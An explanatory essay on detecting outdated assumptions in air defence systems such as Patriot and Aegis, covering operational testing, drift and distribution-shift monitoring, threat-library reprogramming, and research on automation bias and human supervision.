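In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the system in conditions meant to resemble war. Under the Army's 1996 plan for testing a Patriot upgrade (Ash et al.), crews would track live aircraft without firing, fight simulated battles, and fire two missiles at two targets. The testers also had to check that the upgrade had not made Patriot worse at anything it could already do.

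An upgrade can make a system worse in some situations. The 2013 report on Patriot from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing, describes a trial in which new software did better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The details were classified.

Realistic traffic is hard to provide. Suppose that software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights, the illustrative rate used earlier for Iraq. If testers fly 50 aircraft a day for 30 days, their chance of seeing the mistake even once is:

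1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,500 ≈ 14%

Testers would need about 30,000 randomly chosen flights for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one flight in 10,000. They can find such faults in far fewer flights by deliberately choosing difficult ones. A few dozen descents towards a Patriot battery with the transponder switched off might have revealed the problem that killed the Tornado's crew. Recordings of real air traffic can add many thousands of ordinary flights at little cost.

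Ten years after the shootdowns in Iraq, the test office was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, sensors and weapons. The Army had dealt with 14 of the office's 21 outstanding recommendations, but not this one. In that year's successful flight tests, Patriot intercepted four ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets, but the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 had not been caused by an inability to hit missiles.

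Testers can find faults that grow with time by running the system continuously for long periods. The Army tested Patriot's clock this way only after the Dhahran attack. The run should last as long as the system could plausibly operate, even if doctrine says that crews will restart it sooner. Testers should also measure errors during the run, because they can detect a small, steadily growing error long before the system fails. Some faults take too long to appear in a run, but testers can trigger them early. For example, a 32-bit count of milliseconds overflows after about 50 days, and testers can find this in minutes by setting the count forward.

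Crews also behave differently when they know what is coming. If they expect a single target at ten o'clock, they will be alert at ten, and any alarm will almost certainly be real. The 2013 report therefore recommended launches at unannounced times within long periods. It also recommended test units with a realistic mix of skill. Many experienced operators had left the test unit before the software trial, so the results depended partly on who remained.

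Testers can simulate thousands of attacks, but simulations contain assumptions too. If the same outdated intelligence shapes both the simulated missile and the software that must recognise it, the software will pass. To validate a simulation, testers predict how a real target will look to the radar, then fly one and compare the prediction with what the radar detects. They have to repeat this when the threat changes. In 2013 the test office was still asking the Army to fly an anti-radiation missile target against Patriot for this purpose, although Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for that kind of missile.

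### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Pentagon's testing-oversight office in 1983, partly because of failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to remove duplicated work and cut its staff. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members.

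Other sources give different starting figures. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian positions totalling 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from two Democratic members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same GAO report for a fall from 126 to 30. It is unclear why the figures differ, but on any of them the office lost about two-thirds or more of its civilian positions. By January 2026 it had regained only some of them.

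The number of weapon programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. But the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three before the cut to nearly four in January 2026. GAO says several factors shortened the list, so the staff cuts may not fully explain it.

Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Staff have an interest in opposing cuts to their own office, but losing expertise is a plausible danger for a system like Patriot, whose testers must understand both the software and the threat. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might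 get worse without any effect on safety. GAO's published summary does not name a weapon that went into service with a defect because of the cuts.

Outsiders now have less evidence to judge by, because on 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since a list of Patriot's weaknesses would help an attacker. But the office already put the most sensitive findings in classified reports, and the public ones let outsiders see when the same recommendation stayed open for years. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies online.

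### An assumption register for a radar near an airport

A small unit can combine these methods in an assumption register. In this fictional example with invented numbers, an army moves an air defence radar from open country, where nearly all the traffic was military, to a coast near a busy airport.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Sign of failure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft answer military IFF | 98% replied at the old site | More than 5% of known friendly or civilian flights do not reply | Stop treating silence as a sign of hostility; connect to the airport's flight data |
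| An aircraft descending towards the radar is attacking | Two years of recordings, with no airport nearby | The software labels any scheduled arrival hostile | Require an operator's approval to fire; correct the criteria and retest |
| False echoes come from fixed objects, which a stored map removes | A survey of hills and buildings at the old site | More than ten false tracks an hour in rough seas | Survey again in calm and rough weather; adjust the filters |
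| The computer never has to follow more than 100 objects | A peak of 35 at the old site | The count passes 80 | Test with 200 simulated objects; reduce the search area until the software passes |

Everything in the evidence column comes from the old site, so none of it supports using the same settings on the coast. The first assumption will fail on the first day because airliners do not carry military IFF. The unit should therefore take the first action before it switches to any mode in which the software can fire.

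The signs include numbers so that two people looking at the same data will agree on whether an assumption has failed. The Patriot Project Office's 1991 warning about "very long run times" lacked a number. Each entry also needs a named person who must act and a date for the next check. Before relying on the radar, the unit can test most of these assumptions at the new site with the launchers disconnected. It can then keep watching the same signs with live data.

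### What these methods miss

People can record an assumption in a register only if they notice it. The designers of the Thule radar did not consider that it might detect the Moon, and more questions about Soviet missiles would not have helped them notice this. A trial at the site might have, since the Moon set off an alarm within four days of the radar's opening. But a trial will not reveal a weapon that the enemy has kept secret or a tactic that it has not yet tried.

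Analysing assumptions is also a poor way to find ordinary programming mistakes, such as the incomplete clock correction that Skeel describes. A register of assumptions might have listed Patriot's clock as accurate and cited the new subroutine as evidence. To find the error, somebody would have had to inspect the code or run the system long enough for the error to show.

Organisations sometimes field a system even after tests have revealed a problem. Before the 2003 war, the Army already had evidence that Patriot misclassified tracks and that Mode 4 performed poorly, so more testing would probably have produced the same findings.

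## How can a mismatch be detected while a system is in service?

Once a system is in use, it produces data about conditions that nobody planned for or tested. An armed force can search this data for signs that an assumption has failed, after a battle or continuously while the system runs.

### Recording and review after engagements

A ship or battery can record what its radar detected, how the software classified each object and what the crew did. Reviewers then compare the recording with independent evidence, such as flight plans, wreckage or another unit's radar data. They can also replay the raw data through the software with different settings to see whether the result changes.

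The US Navy did a review of this kind after engagements in the Red Sea in October 2016. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Combat Generates High Velocity Learning*, perhaps the most significant lesson was how coastal conditions affected the ships' combat systems in a real fight. Until then, the Navy's best evidence had come from simulations and from live firings off Virginia and Southern California, where conditions are easier. The Navy had been sending Aegis ships into coastal waters since at least 1988, so the evidence from the Red Sea came late.

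The US Navy has reviewed engagements much faster since the Houthis began attacking ships in 2023. Each ship sends a "storyboard" of what happened, along with data from its radars, sensors and combat system (Navy Times, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, 2024). Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins University and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin examine this material and first tell the ships about anything urgent, such as new enemy behaviour or a better way to configure the radar.

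Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, commander of the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that retrieving and analysing a ship's data had taken about 40 days after the first engagement but now took 48 hours, plus a few more hours for final checks. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, noted that the Navy no longer had to send physical tapes of Aegis data around the world.

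Software corrections reached the fleet in two weeks to three months, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, US Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks*. Changes to settings can be much quicker. The crew of the destroyer *Stockdale* used analysis from shore to adjust their radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship sailed into danger, an admiral said in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

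These figures come from officials describing their own programme and do not show how many corrections dealt with outdated assumptions. Fast reviews also did not prevent the *Gettysburg* shootdown in December 2024. The cruiser's IFF had been failing for weeks, but a review that starts from an engagement can easily miss a fault that appears on days without one.

Monitoring can miss cases in which nobody fired. The battery at Dhahran never engaged the Scud, and NORAD's software discarded the slow returns that balloons would have produced. A useful recording therefore has to include some of the data the software discards. Keeping all of it may take too much storage, but a random sample would show what kinds of object the filters remove.

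### Electronic-warfare reprogramming

Military aircraft carry receivers that identify enemy radars by their signals. The receiver measures properties such as a signal's frequency, pulse length and number of pulses per second, then looks for a match in its threat library. If the enemy changes a radar, its library entry becomes outdated. Electronic-warfare reprogramming is the organised search for such changes, followed by an update to the library or the software. The best public descriptions concern aircraft, but the same method can work for any air defence system that has a threat library.

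The US Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) divides the work into four steps. Analysts detect a change, determine its effect on each system, reprogram the system if necessary, and deliver the update.

Suppose a library lists a radar as sending 1,000 to 1,200 pulses per second, and an aircraft records what seems to be the same radar sending 1,500 (these numbers are invented). Analysts use computer models to flag such differences, then decide whether the radar has a new mode, the recording is faulty, or the signal came from something else. Meanwhile, engineers can test in a laboratory whether the aircraft's receiver still recognises the radar. If it does, they may not need to change anything.

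If the receiver fails, the Air Force can add a new library entry, change its tactics, rewrite the software, modify the hardware or buy new hardware. The reprogramming centre tells units how the change affects their equipment and recommends a temporary measure until the correction is ready.

The Air Force keeps data on American and commercial signals as well as enemy weapons, so a new civilian radar can lead to an update. Aircrew can also request an update, and the manual's valid reasons include changes in the operating environment or in the intended use of the equipment. Somebody could therefore report an outdated assumption before it caused an accident.

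### How long an update takes

In an emergency, a reprogramming centre works around the clock and aims to release a change within 24 hours after the need for it is validated. For an urgent change, the goal is 72 hours. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled update.

In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) give much longer times. They asked the people who do the work how long each step takes.

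| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Gather intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Update the threat library | Within 1 week | 6 months | Nobody ever finds the intelligence |
| Update the aircraft's software | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
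| Test the update | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Install it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The long testing times appear to apply to the aircraft's software, because library updates take hours to test, according to another part of the study. From start to finish, even an emergency library update for one known threat can take weeks or months. A typical software update takes nearly two years.

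Much of the gap between 24 hours and several weeks exists because the two figures measure different periods. The Air Force manual's 24-hour target covers only the time after validation, while the RAND estimate includes collecting and understanding the signal. The RAND figure also reflects experience rather than a target, but it is an estimate from interviews, and the team finished its draft in September 2021.

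The Air Force has tried to speed up updates since then. In Breaking Defense (2023), Colonel Joshua Koslov said the service used to update F-15s and B-52s every three months. He called three hours "our moonshot". In December 2024, a later commander of Koslov's wing was still looking for tools to automate the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission data files*.

Automating one step may not help much, because the work then queues at the next. Vedula and colleagues found shortages of analysts and of test computers, and long safety checks that nobody can skip. Programmers sometimes save time by putting a workaround in the threat library that makes the software respond correctly. This protects aircrew sooner, but it adds another assumption that somebody has to remember, and the workaround may clash with a later software update.

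Whether these delays matter depends on how quickly an adversary's radars change. If they change slowly, an update that takes a year may be soon enough. But some modern radars can generate a signal that nobody has recorded before and switch to another moments later. The RAND team thinks aircraft facing these radars need new responses within seconds or minutes, and it recommends machine learning that adapts during the flight. That would remove most of the delay, but also the analysts who now check whether a flagged change is real.

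### Two kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. Let x be what the sensors measure about an object, such as its speed and height, and let y be what the object really is. The designers built and tested the software for one joint distribution of x and y, p_design(x, y). Under distribution shift, the joint distribution in service, p_use(x, y), is different.

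The joint probability can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x) = p(y) × p(x given y)

In the first kind of shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y given x) stays the same. For example, a radar that moves to a busier region may detect many more objects at 20,000 feet, although an object with a given speed, height and flight path is as likely to be hostile as before. The software's rules may still be right, but it now relies on parts of them that the designers hardly tested.

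In the second kind, the base rate changes: p(y) is different, but p(x given y) stays the same. Missiles and airliners look just as they did, but there are now far more airliners. If the software's probabilities were accurate before, somebody can correct them without retraining or redesigning it:

new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in design)

Suppose the designers expected 90% of objects to be hostile (odds of 9 to 1), but in service only 1% are (odds of 1 to 99). If the software rates an object 99.9% likely to be hostile, the odds under the designers' assumption are 999 to 1. The formula reduces these to about 1.12 to 1, a probability of 53%.

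A battery can estimate the new base rate from the software's own labels, even though some of them are wrong:

base rate = (share labelled hostile − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the software detects 99% of hostile objects, mislabels 1% of the others as hostile and calls 20 objects in 1,000 hostile, the base rate of hostile objects is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01), or about 1%. This works only if the two error rates are the same in service as in testing.

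Real changes don't always fit either definition. When Russia's ballistic missiles began to manoeuvre late in flight, p(x given y) changed, because the same kind of weapon produced different measurements. An enemy can also attack with drones that look exactly like civilian ones. Measurements that used to indicate a civilian drone may then come from an attacking one, and nobody can detect this change from the measurements alone.

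### A running total that detects drift

Some mismatches grow slowly, and a person looking at individual readings may not notice them. A cumulative-sum monitor adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the size of the latest deviation and k is the amount the operators tolerate. The total S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

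Patriot's range gate in 1991 is a good example because GAO published its drift rate. For a Scud, the gate moved about 6.9 metres for every hour since the last restart. The table shows an hourly check with k = 5 metres and h = 50 metres.

| Hour | Offset x(t) | Offset minus k | Total S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 22.6 | 49.0 |
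| 5 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 78.5 |

The total passes 50 at hour 5, so the alarm comes about 15 hours before the battery would lose track of a Scud. The monitor would have raised the alarm even if nobody suspected the clock, because it measures how far off the prediction was, whatever the cause.

In this example, which ignores noise, a simple alarm for any offset above 30 metres would also have sounded at hour 5. Real radar measurements scatter, and one bad reading of 40 metres would set off the simple alarm. The same reading would raise a cumulative total of zero only to 35, and the total would then fall by up to 5 an hour. A steady offset of 10 metres would never set off the simple alarm, but it would add 5 to the total every hour and trigger the monitor at hour 11.

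The example also assumes that the battery can measure the offset, which it can do only when it has something to track. Scuds were rare, so most of the readings would have had to come from aircraft. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the gate would have shifted only about 0.86 metres an hour. With the same k and h, the alarm would have come at hour 17, three hours before the system could no longer track Scuds.

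Engineers could avoid this by dividing each offset by the target's speed. The result is the error in time, which is the same for any target. They would then set k and h in seconds. Slow aircraft would give less precise readings, but there would be many more of them.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Software that uses machine learning derives at least some of its classification criteria from examples. If the examples include only aircraft and missiles, the program may label a balloon as one or the other with high confidence. Researchers therefore add a second test, called out-of-distribution detection, to identify inputs unlike the training examples.

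Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it will give a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher "strangeness" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) also used a cumulative sum in a field test, described in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*. They recorded ships' identification broadcasts in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days in September 2026. A ship can claim any identity in these broadcasts, but tiny flaws in its transmitter make the signal distinctive. The researchers trained a neural network on signals from 35 ships, then tested it at least ten days later on traffic that included 31 unfamiliar ships with enough broadcasts to assess.

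The researchers measured each broadcast's distance to the ten most similar signals from known ships. A running total rose if that distance was among the largest 9.5% for known ships and fell otherwise. After up to 50 broadcasts, the method reached an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.899 for judging each broadcast separately. At the chosen threshold, it detected 88.8% of sequences from unfamiliar ships and gave false alarms for 5.3% of those from known ships.

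That false alarm rate would be a problem if unfamiliar transmitters were rare. If one sequence in 100 came from an unfamiliar ship, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. AUROC does not depend on how rare the unfamiliar inputs are, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on machine uncertainty, recommends AUPRC, which takes into account the share of alarms that are correct.

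The general detector, which looks for unfamiliar transmitters, did no better than chance (AUROC 0.500) when one known ship claimed to be another, because the transmitter was familiar. Comparing the signal with past signals from the claimed ship raised the AUROC to 0.991.

In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identified drones by their control and video signals. They used a second network to generate artificial signals that stand in for unknown drones, then retrained the last part of the classifier on these signals. On a public dataset with 25 types of drone, accuracy was 95.12% when every type was known and 96.08% when some were not. These figures do not measure the rate of false alarms in a real airspace. The method also could not identify a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting.

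*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) proposes a simpler rule. The software measures how far a signal is from the average for each known type of drone, and rejects the signal as unknown if it is too far from the nearest:

threshold = average distance within the type + 3 standard deviations

The rule assumes that these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. If they do, it will wrongly reject about 0.13% of familiar drones. With a different distribution, it could wrongly reject up to 10%, about 75 times as many.

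*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that most of these detectors test whether an input looks unusual to the network, not whether it comes from a different source. A network that learns to separate missiles from aircraft may rely mostly on speed. A new missile that flies as fast as a fighter could look like an ordinary fighter to that network, even if its radar echo is quite different. The best way to measure an input's distance from the training data also depends on what the unfamiliar objects are like, which the designers do not know.

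Published scores can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a category the network had trained on. The detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, but 0.911 once the researchers corrected the error. Somebody should check what the testers counted as unfamiliar before an army relies on such a score.

None of these four experiments or proposals involved a weapon. The ship test is the most relevant because it used live traffic and had a ten-day gap between training and testing. An air defence system would face longer gaps and an enemy trying to deceive it.

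### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor is also software with design assumptions, and these can fail for the same reasons as the ones it checks. Abdul Razak and colleagues first set their monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of known ships' sequences as unfamiliar. Ten days later, the same threshold wrongly flagged 20.9%, because the known ships' signals had changed slightly.

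The mathematical guarantee on false alarms did not hold. At one threshold, the theory predicted an average of at least 21,000 broadcasts before a false alarm, but the researchers measured about 108. The theory assumed that later signals from known ships would resemble earlier ones, which is the assumption a monitor for distribution shift most needs to test.

The researchers reduced the false alarm rate to 5.3% by recalculating the threshold with the first 4.7 hours of the known ships' new traffic. This correction is sensible, but it requires that traffic to be genuine. If an attacker transmits under a known ship's identity during those hours, the threshold rises and later attacks become harder to detect. An enemy who knows about a cumulative-sum monitor could also try to keep each deviation below k so that the total never grows.

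### Few engagements and uncertain answers

Real engagements are too rare to reveal a small error rate reliably. American Patriot units made 11 in Iraq in 2003, by Hawley's count. Even if all 11 had been correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would have been 24%. Everyday air traffic provides far more data. It can show how often the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, but not how often the reverse happens, because almost all of the traffic is friendly or civilian.

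An enemy can keep a radar mode secret until a war starts, so practising quick updates may be more useful than trying to complete the threat library in peacetime.

Reviewers often don't learn what an object was, as with the three objects that fighters shot down in February 2023 after the Chinese balloon. Nobody can then tell whether the software labelled the object correctly. Monitoring the system's inputs doesn't require knowing what the object was, but it can show only that conditions have changed, and the change may be harmless.

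### What to do when an alarm sounds

An alarm should show which assumption may have failed, by how much, and what the crew should do. For the Patriot clock, it could have read, "Range gate offset 34 metres after 5 hours. Restart within 10 hours."

A monitor can be more sensitive when the response to an alarm is less disruptive. If a false alarm only causes a restart of about a minute and a half, one a day is acceptable. If the response is to shut a battery down for hours during an attack, the threshold has to be much higher, or the crew will start ignoring the alarms. It may be better to set two thresholds, a lower one that starts a check and a higher one that restricts the system.

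The restriction should apply only to the functions that depend on the doubtful assumption. If the software's labels for aircraft become unreliable, the system could stop engaging aircraft automatically while continuing to defend against ballistic missiles. The display must make the new mode obvious, to avoid the kind of confusion that apparently preceded the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

The system should label an unfamiliar object "unknown". Treating it as hostile would repeat the mistake of treating a silent transponder as a sign of a missile, and treating it as harmless would let an enemy's newest weapon through. If there is time, the crew can ask for a report from a different kind of sensor. There may not be time if the object is fast, so commanders need to decide beforehand what the system does with an unknown object that is seconds away.

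The unit should save the raw data from before and after the alarm and send it to the software's maintainers. It also needs to test the monitor regularly, for example by adding an artificial target with a known offset of 30 metres. Otherwise, a long period without alarms could mean either that the system is accurate or that the monitor has stopped working.

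## Can a human supervisor compensate for outdated settings?

Armed forces usually expect operators to catch the mistakes that tests and monitors miss. The Army knew that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators could compensate, but Hawley reported in 2007 that nobody had ever verified this in testing. Boeing made a similar assumption about its 737 MAX airliner when it rated the hazards of new flight-control software by how it expected pilots to react if the software misfired. According to an American safety review that CSET quotes, the software misfired on three flights, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had expected.

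### What the operator can see

Patriot's software applies its classification criteria to choose the symbol an operator sees on the display. If the criteria are out of date, a wrong symbol looks the same as a correct one. A faulty radar, by contrast, may make a track flicker or jump, which gives the operator a reason to doubt it. Operators also cannot question a track that never reaches the display. Aegis, for example, can automatically remove tracks that meet preset criteria for false returns, such as those from weather.

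How much a supervisor helps depends on how many of the software's errors that person fails to notice:

share of wrong actions = software's error rate × share of its errors that the operator misses

Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes an error once in 100 cases. If the operator misses 10% of its errors, one wrong action in 1,000 gets through. If the operator has no independent information and misses 90%, nine in 1,000 get through, compared with ten if there were no supervisor. A second person looking at the same display would add little, because the symbol that misled one operator would probably mislead the other.

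Even information from the same radar can be useful, as long as the doubtful criteria have not shaped it. In 2003 the officers at a third Patriot battery held their fire after they checked the object's flight data rather than relying on the label "ballistic missile". But a separate source can repeat an old assumption. The crews near Karbala had heard briefings that predicted heavy missile attacks, so a false missile symbol matched what they expected to see.

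### A minute of panic

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot operators vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the laboratory read the inquiry reports on the shootdowns in Iraq, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train.

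Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They can't stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens. If something goes wrong, people who have only been monitoring are slower to notice it and take control, because they first have to work out what is going on. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time for that. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds to decide, while the RAF's inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

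The crews did what the Army had taught them to do, so better vigilance would not have been enough. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised firing a missile much as they practised setting up the equipment, as a routine to memorise, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode the crew has selected.

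Over 25 years, upgrades gradually turned Patriot's operators into supervisors, but the Army's experts on human performance still assessed the system as though people controlled it by hand, focusing on controls, symbols and questionnaires. When tests showed that operators were struggling, officials often dismissed this as a training problem to fix later, and mostly never fixed it.

### What happened after the reforms

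After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions, and put cases like those in Iraq into its training. Instructors taught crews how to query the system to check a label. New software, PDB-6, was meant to correct many of the problems that appeared in Iraq.

The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. It was meant to give the supervisor a wider view of the airspace. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the "two people inside a van" at each battery.

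In the operational test of PDB-6, which followed a training period that ended in summer 2006, Hawley found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". So were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and radar tracks that the system dropped or matched incorrectly.

The test is weaker evidence about the new center than it seems, because the soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and the testers rewrote many of the test events to suit what the soldiers could do. Hawley points out that under these conditions nobody can tell whether a failure comes from the system or the crew. Still, the test suggests that extra information and oversight are not enough if the people using them are unprepared. The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the standard training provided.

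When a test reveals faulty equipment, the programme office must submit a plan to correct it. No such rule covered poor training, so the evaluators could only tell the responsible commands about the problem.

In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gave no numbers, so such incidents may have become rarer. He also complained that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at managing an air battle.

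### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies can separate the effect of automation from the other pressures on a crew. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

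*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites this experiment and others that suggest experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. Wrong advice from a computer made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. In another of Mosier's studies, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook a problem that the automation had not flagged.

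Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of automation bias. Some people don't look at the available evidence against a machine's advice, while others look at it but follow the advice anyway. A person who follows the advice when no contrary evidence is available isn't showing automation bias, even if the action and its result are the same.

When outdated settings cause a system to mislabel an aircraft, telling crews to be more sceptical will not help if they have nothing to check the label against. Jovchevski and colleagues count both Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, partly because the operators had seen that the system was unreliable. But an operator who knows that a system makes mistakes cannot tell from that alone which labels are wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check its label against, so their case looks more like a lack of evidence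 than a refusal to consider it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with some or all of the aircraft's features hidden and seven or ten seconds for each answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

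Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted them in about half of those rounds, so they would have given way in up to 46% of disagreements. Participants who got every practice round right switched in 18% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch, at an estimated 25%, compared with 20% of those with the least background and 16% of those with the most. A short course might therefore make some operators more trusting. However, the experiment did not train anyone, and very few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

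It is also unclear how much of the switching was a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, little better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The participants were ordinary members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the test is still fair because relatively junior personnel do such tasks, but a Patriot operator has had military training and works under orders.

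Telling participants that the algorithm had undergone "extensive testing and training", rather than that it was still being tested, raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. This was one of the smaller effects, but it may matter most for an old system. If operators react this weakly, a note saying that nobody has tested a setting in the current region may not make them much more careful.

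### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar modes, ranging from manual identification to automatic launch, but the two services have given their operators different roles. According to CSET's comparison, the Army leaned towards trusting the machine. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors and officers take part in identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

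More human involvement has its own risks. The crew of *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 although the ship's computers had the correct data. People can also apply an outdated rule, just as software does. A 1991 Navy training text warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised crews to get other units to investigate a silent contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Patriot's criteria contained a similar assumption, which contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

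The accidents clearly support CSET's conclusion that neither approach is fail-safe. They don't show which is safer, because they are few and the two systems have had different missions. The 1991 text also cannot show how the Navy had trained the *Vincennes* crew three years earlier.

The comparison shows that an armed force can change the supervisor's role without buying a new system. It also shows that a formal approval step may achieve little. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person approved engaging a track that the software had misidentified.

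### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence systems have weakened human control in two ways. The systems are often too fast and complex for operators to make a considered decision, and the operators' role has shrunk over the decades as armed forces have automated more tasks. Bode and Watts think this has gradually made a minor role for the operator seem normal, without governments ever openly saying so.

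"Meaning-less Human Control" catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Studying failures is a good way to learn how human control breaks down, but it cannot show how often operators stop a mistake. Human control has also not declined continuously, since the US Army has narrowed its use of Patriot's automatic mode.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation around them; and they must be able to scrutinise the system's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions.

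### When a supervisor makes things worse

Hawley is very critical of Patriot's automatic mode, but he thinks that some attacks require it. If 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the operator can check only six. Hawley also warns that operators who trust the automation too little can supervise it so closely that it cannot respond in time.

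*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the best angle for the climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft experiment and CSET's comparison, says it is a false sense of security to think a human in the loop will prevent accidents.

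The catapult example best supports automation where engineers know the conditions well. Each launch is much the same, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer. An air defence system may face a new enemy tactic or a new civilian air route, so its past performance is a weaker reason to keep people out of the decision.

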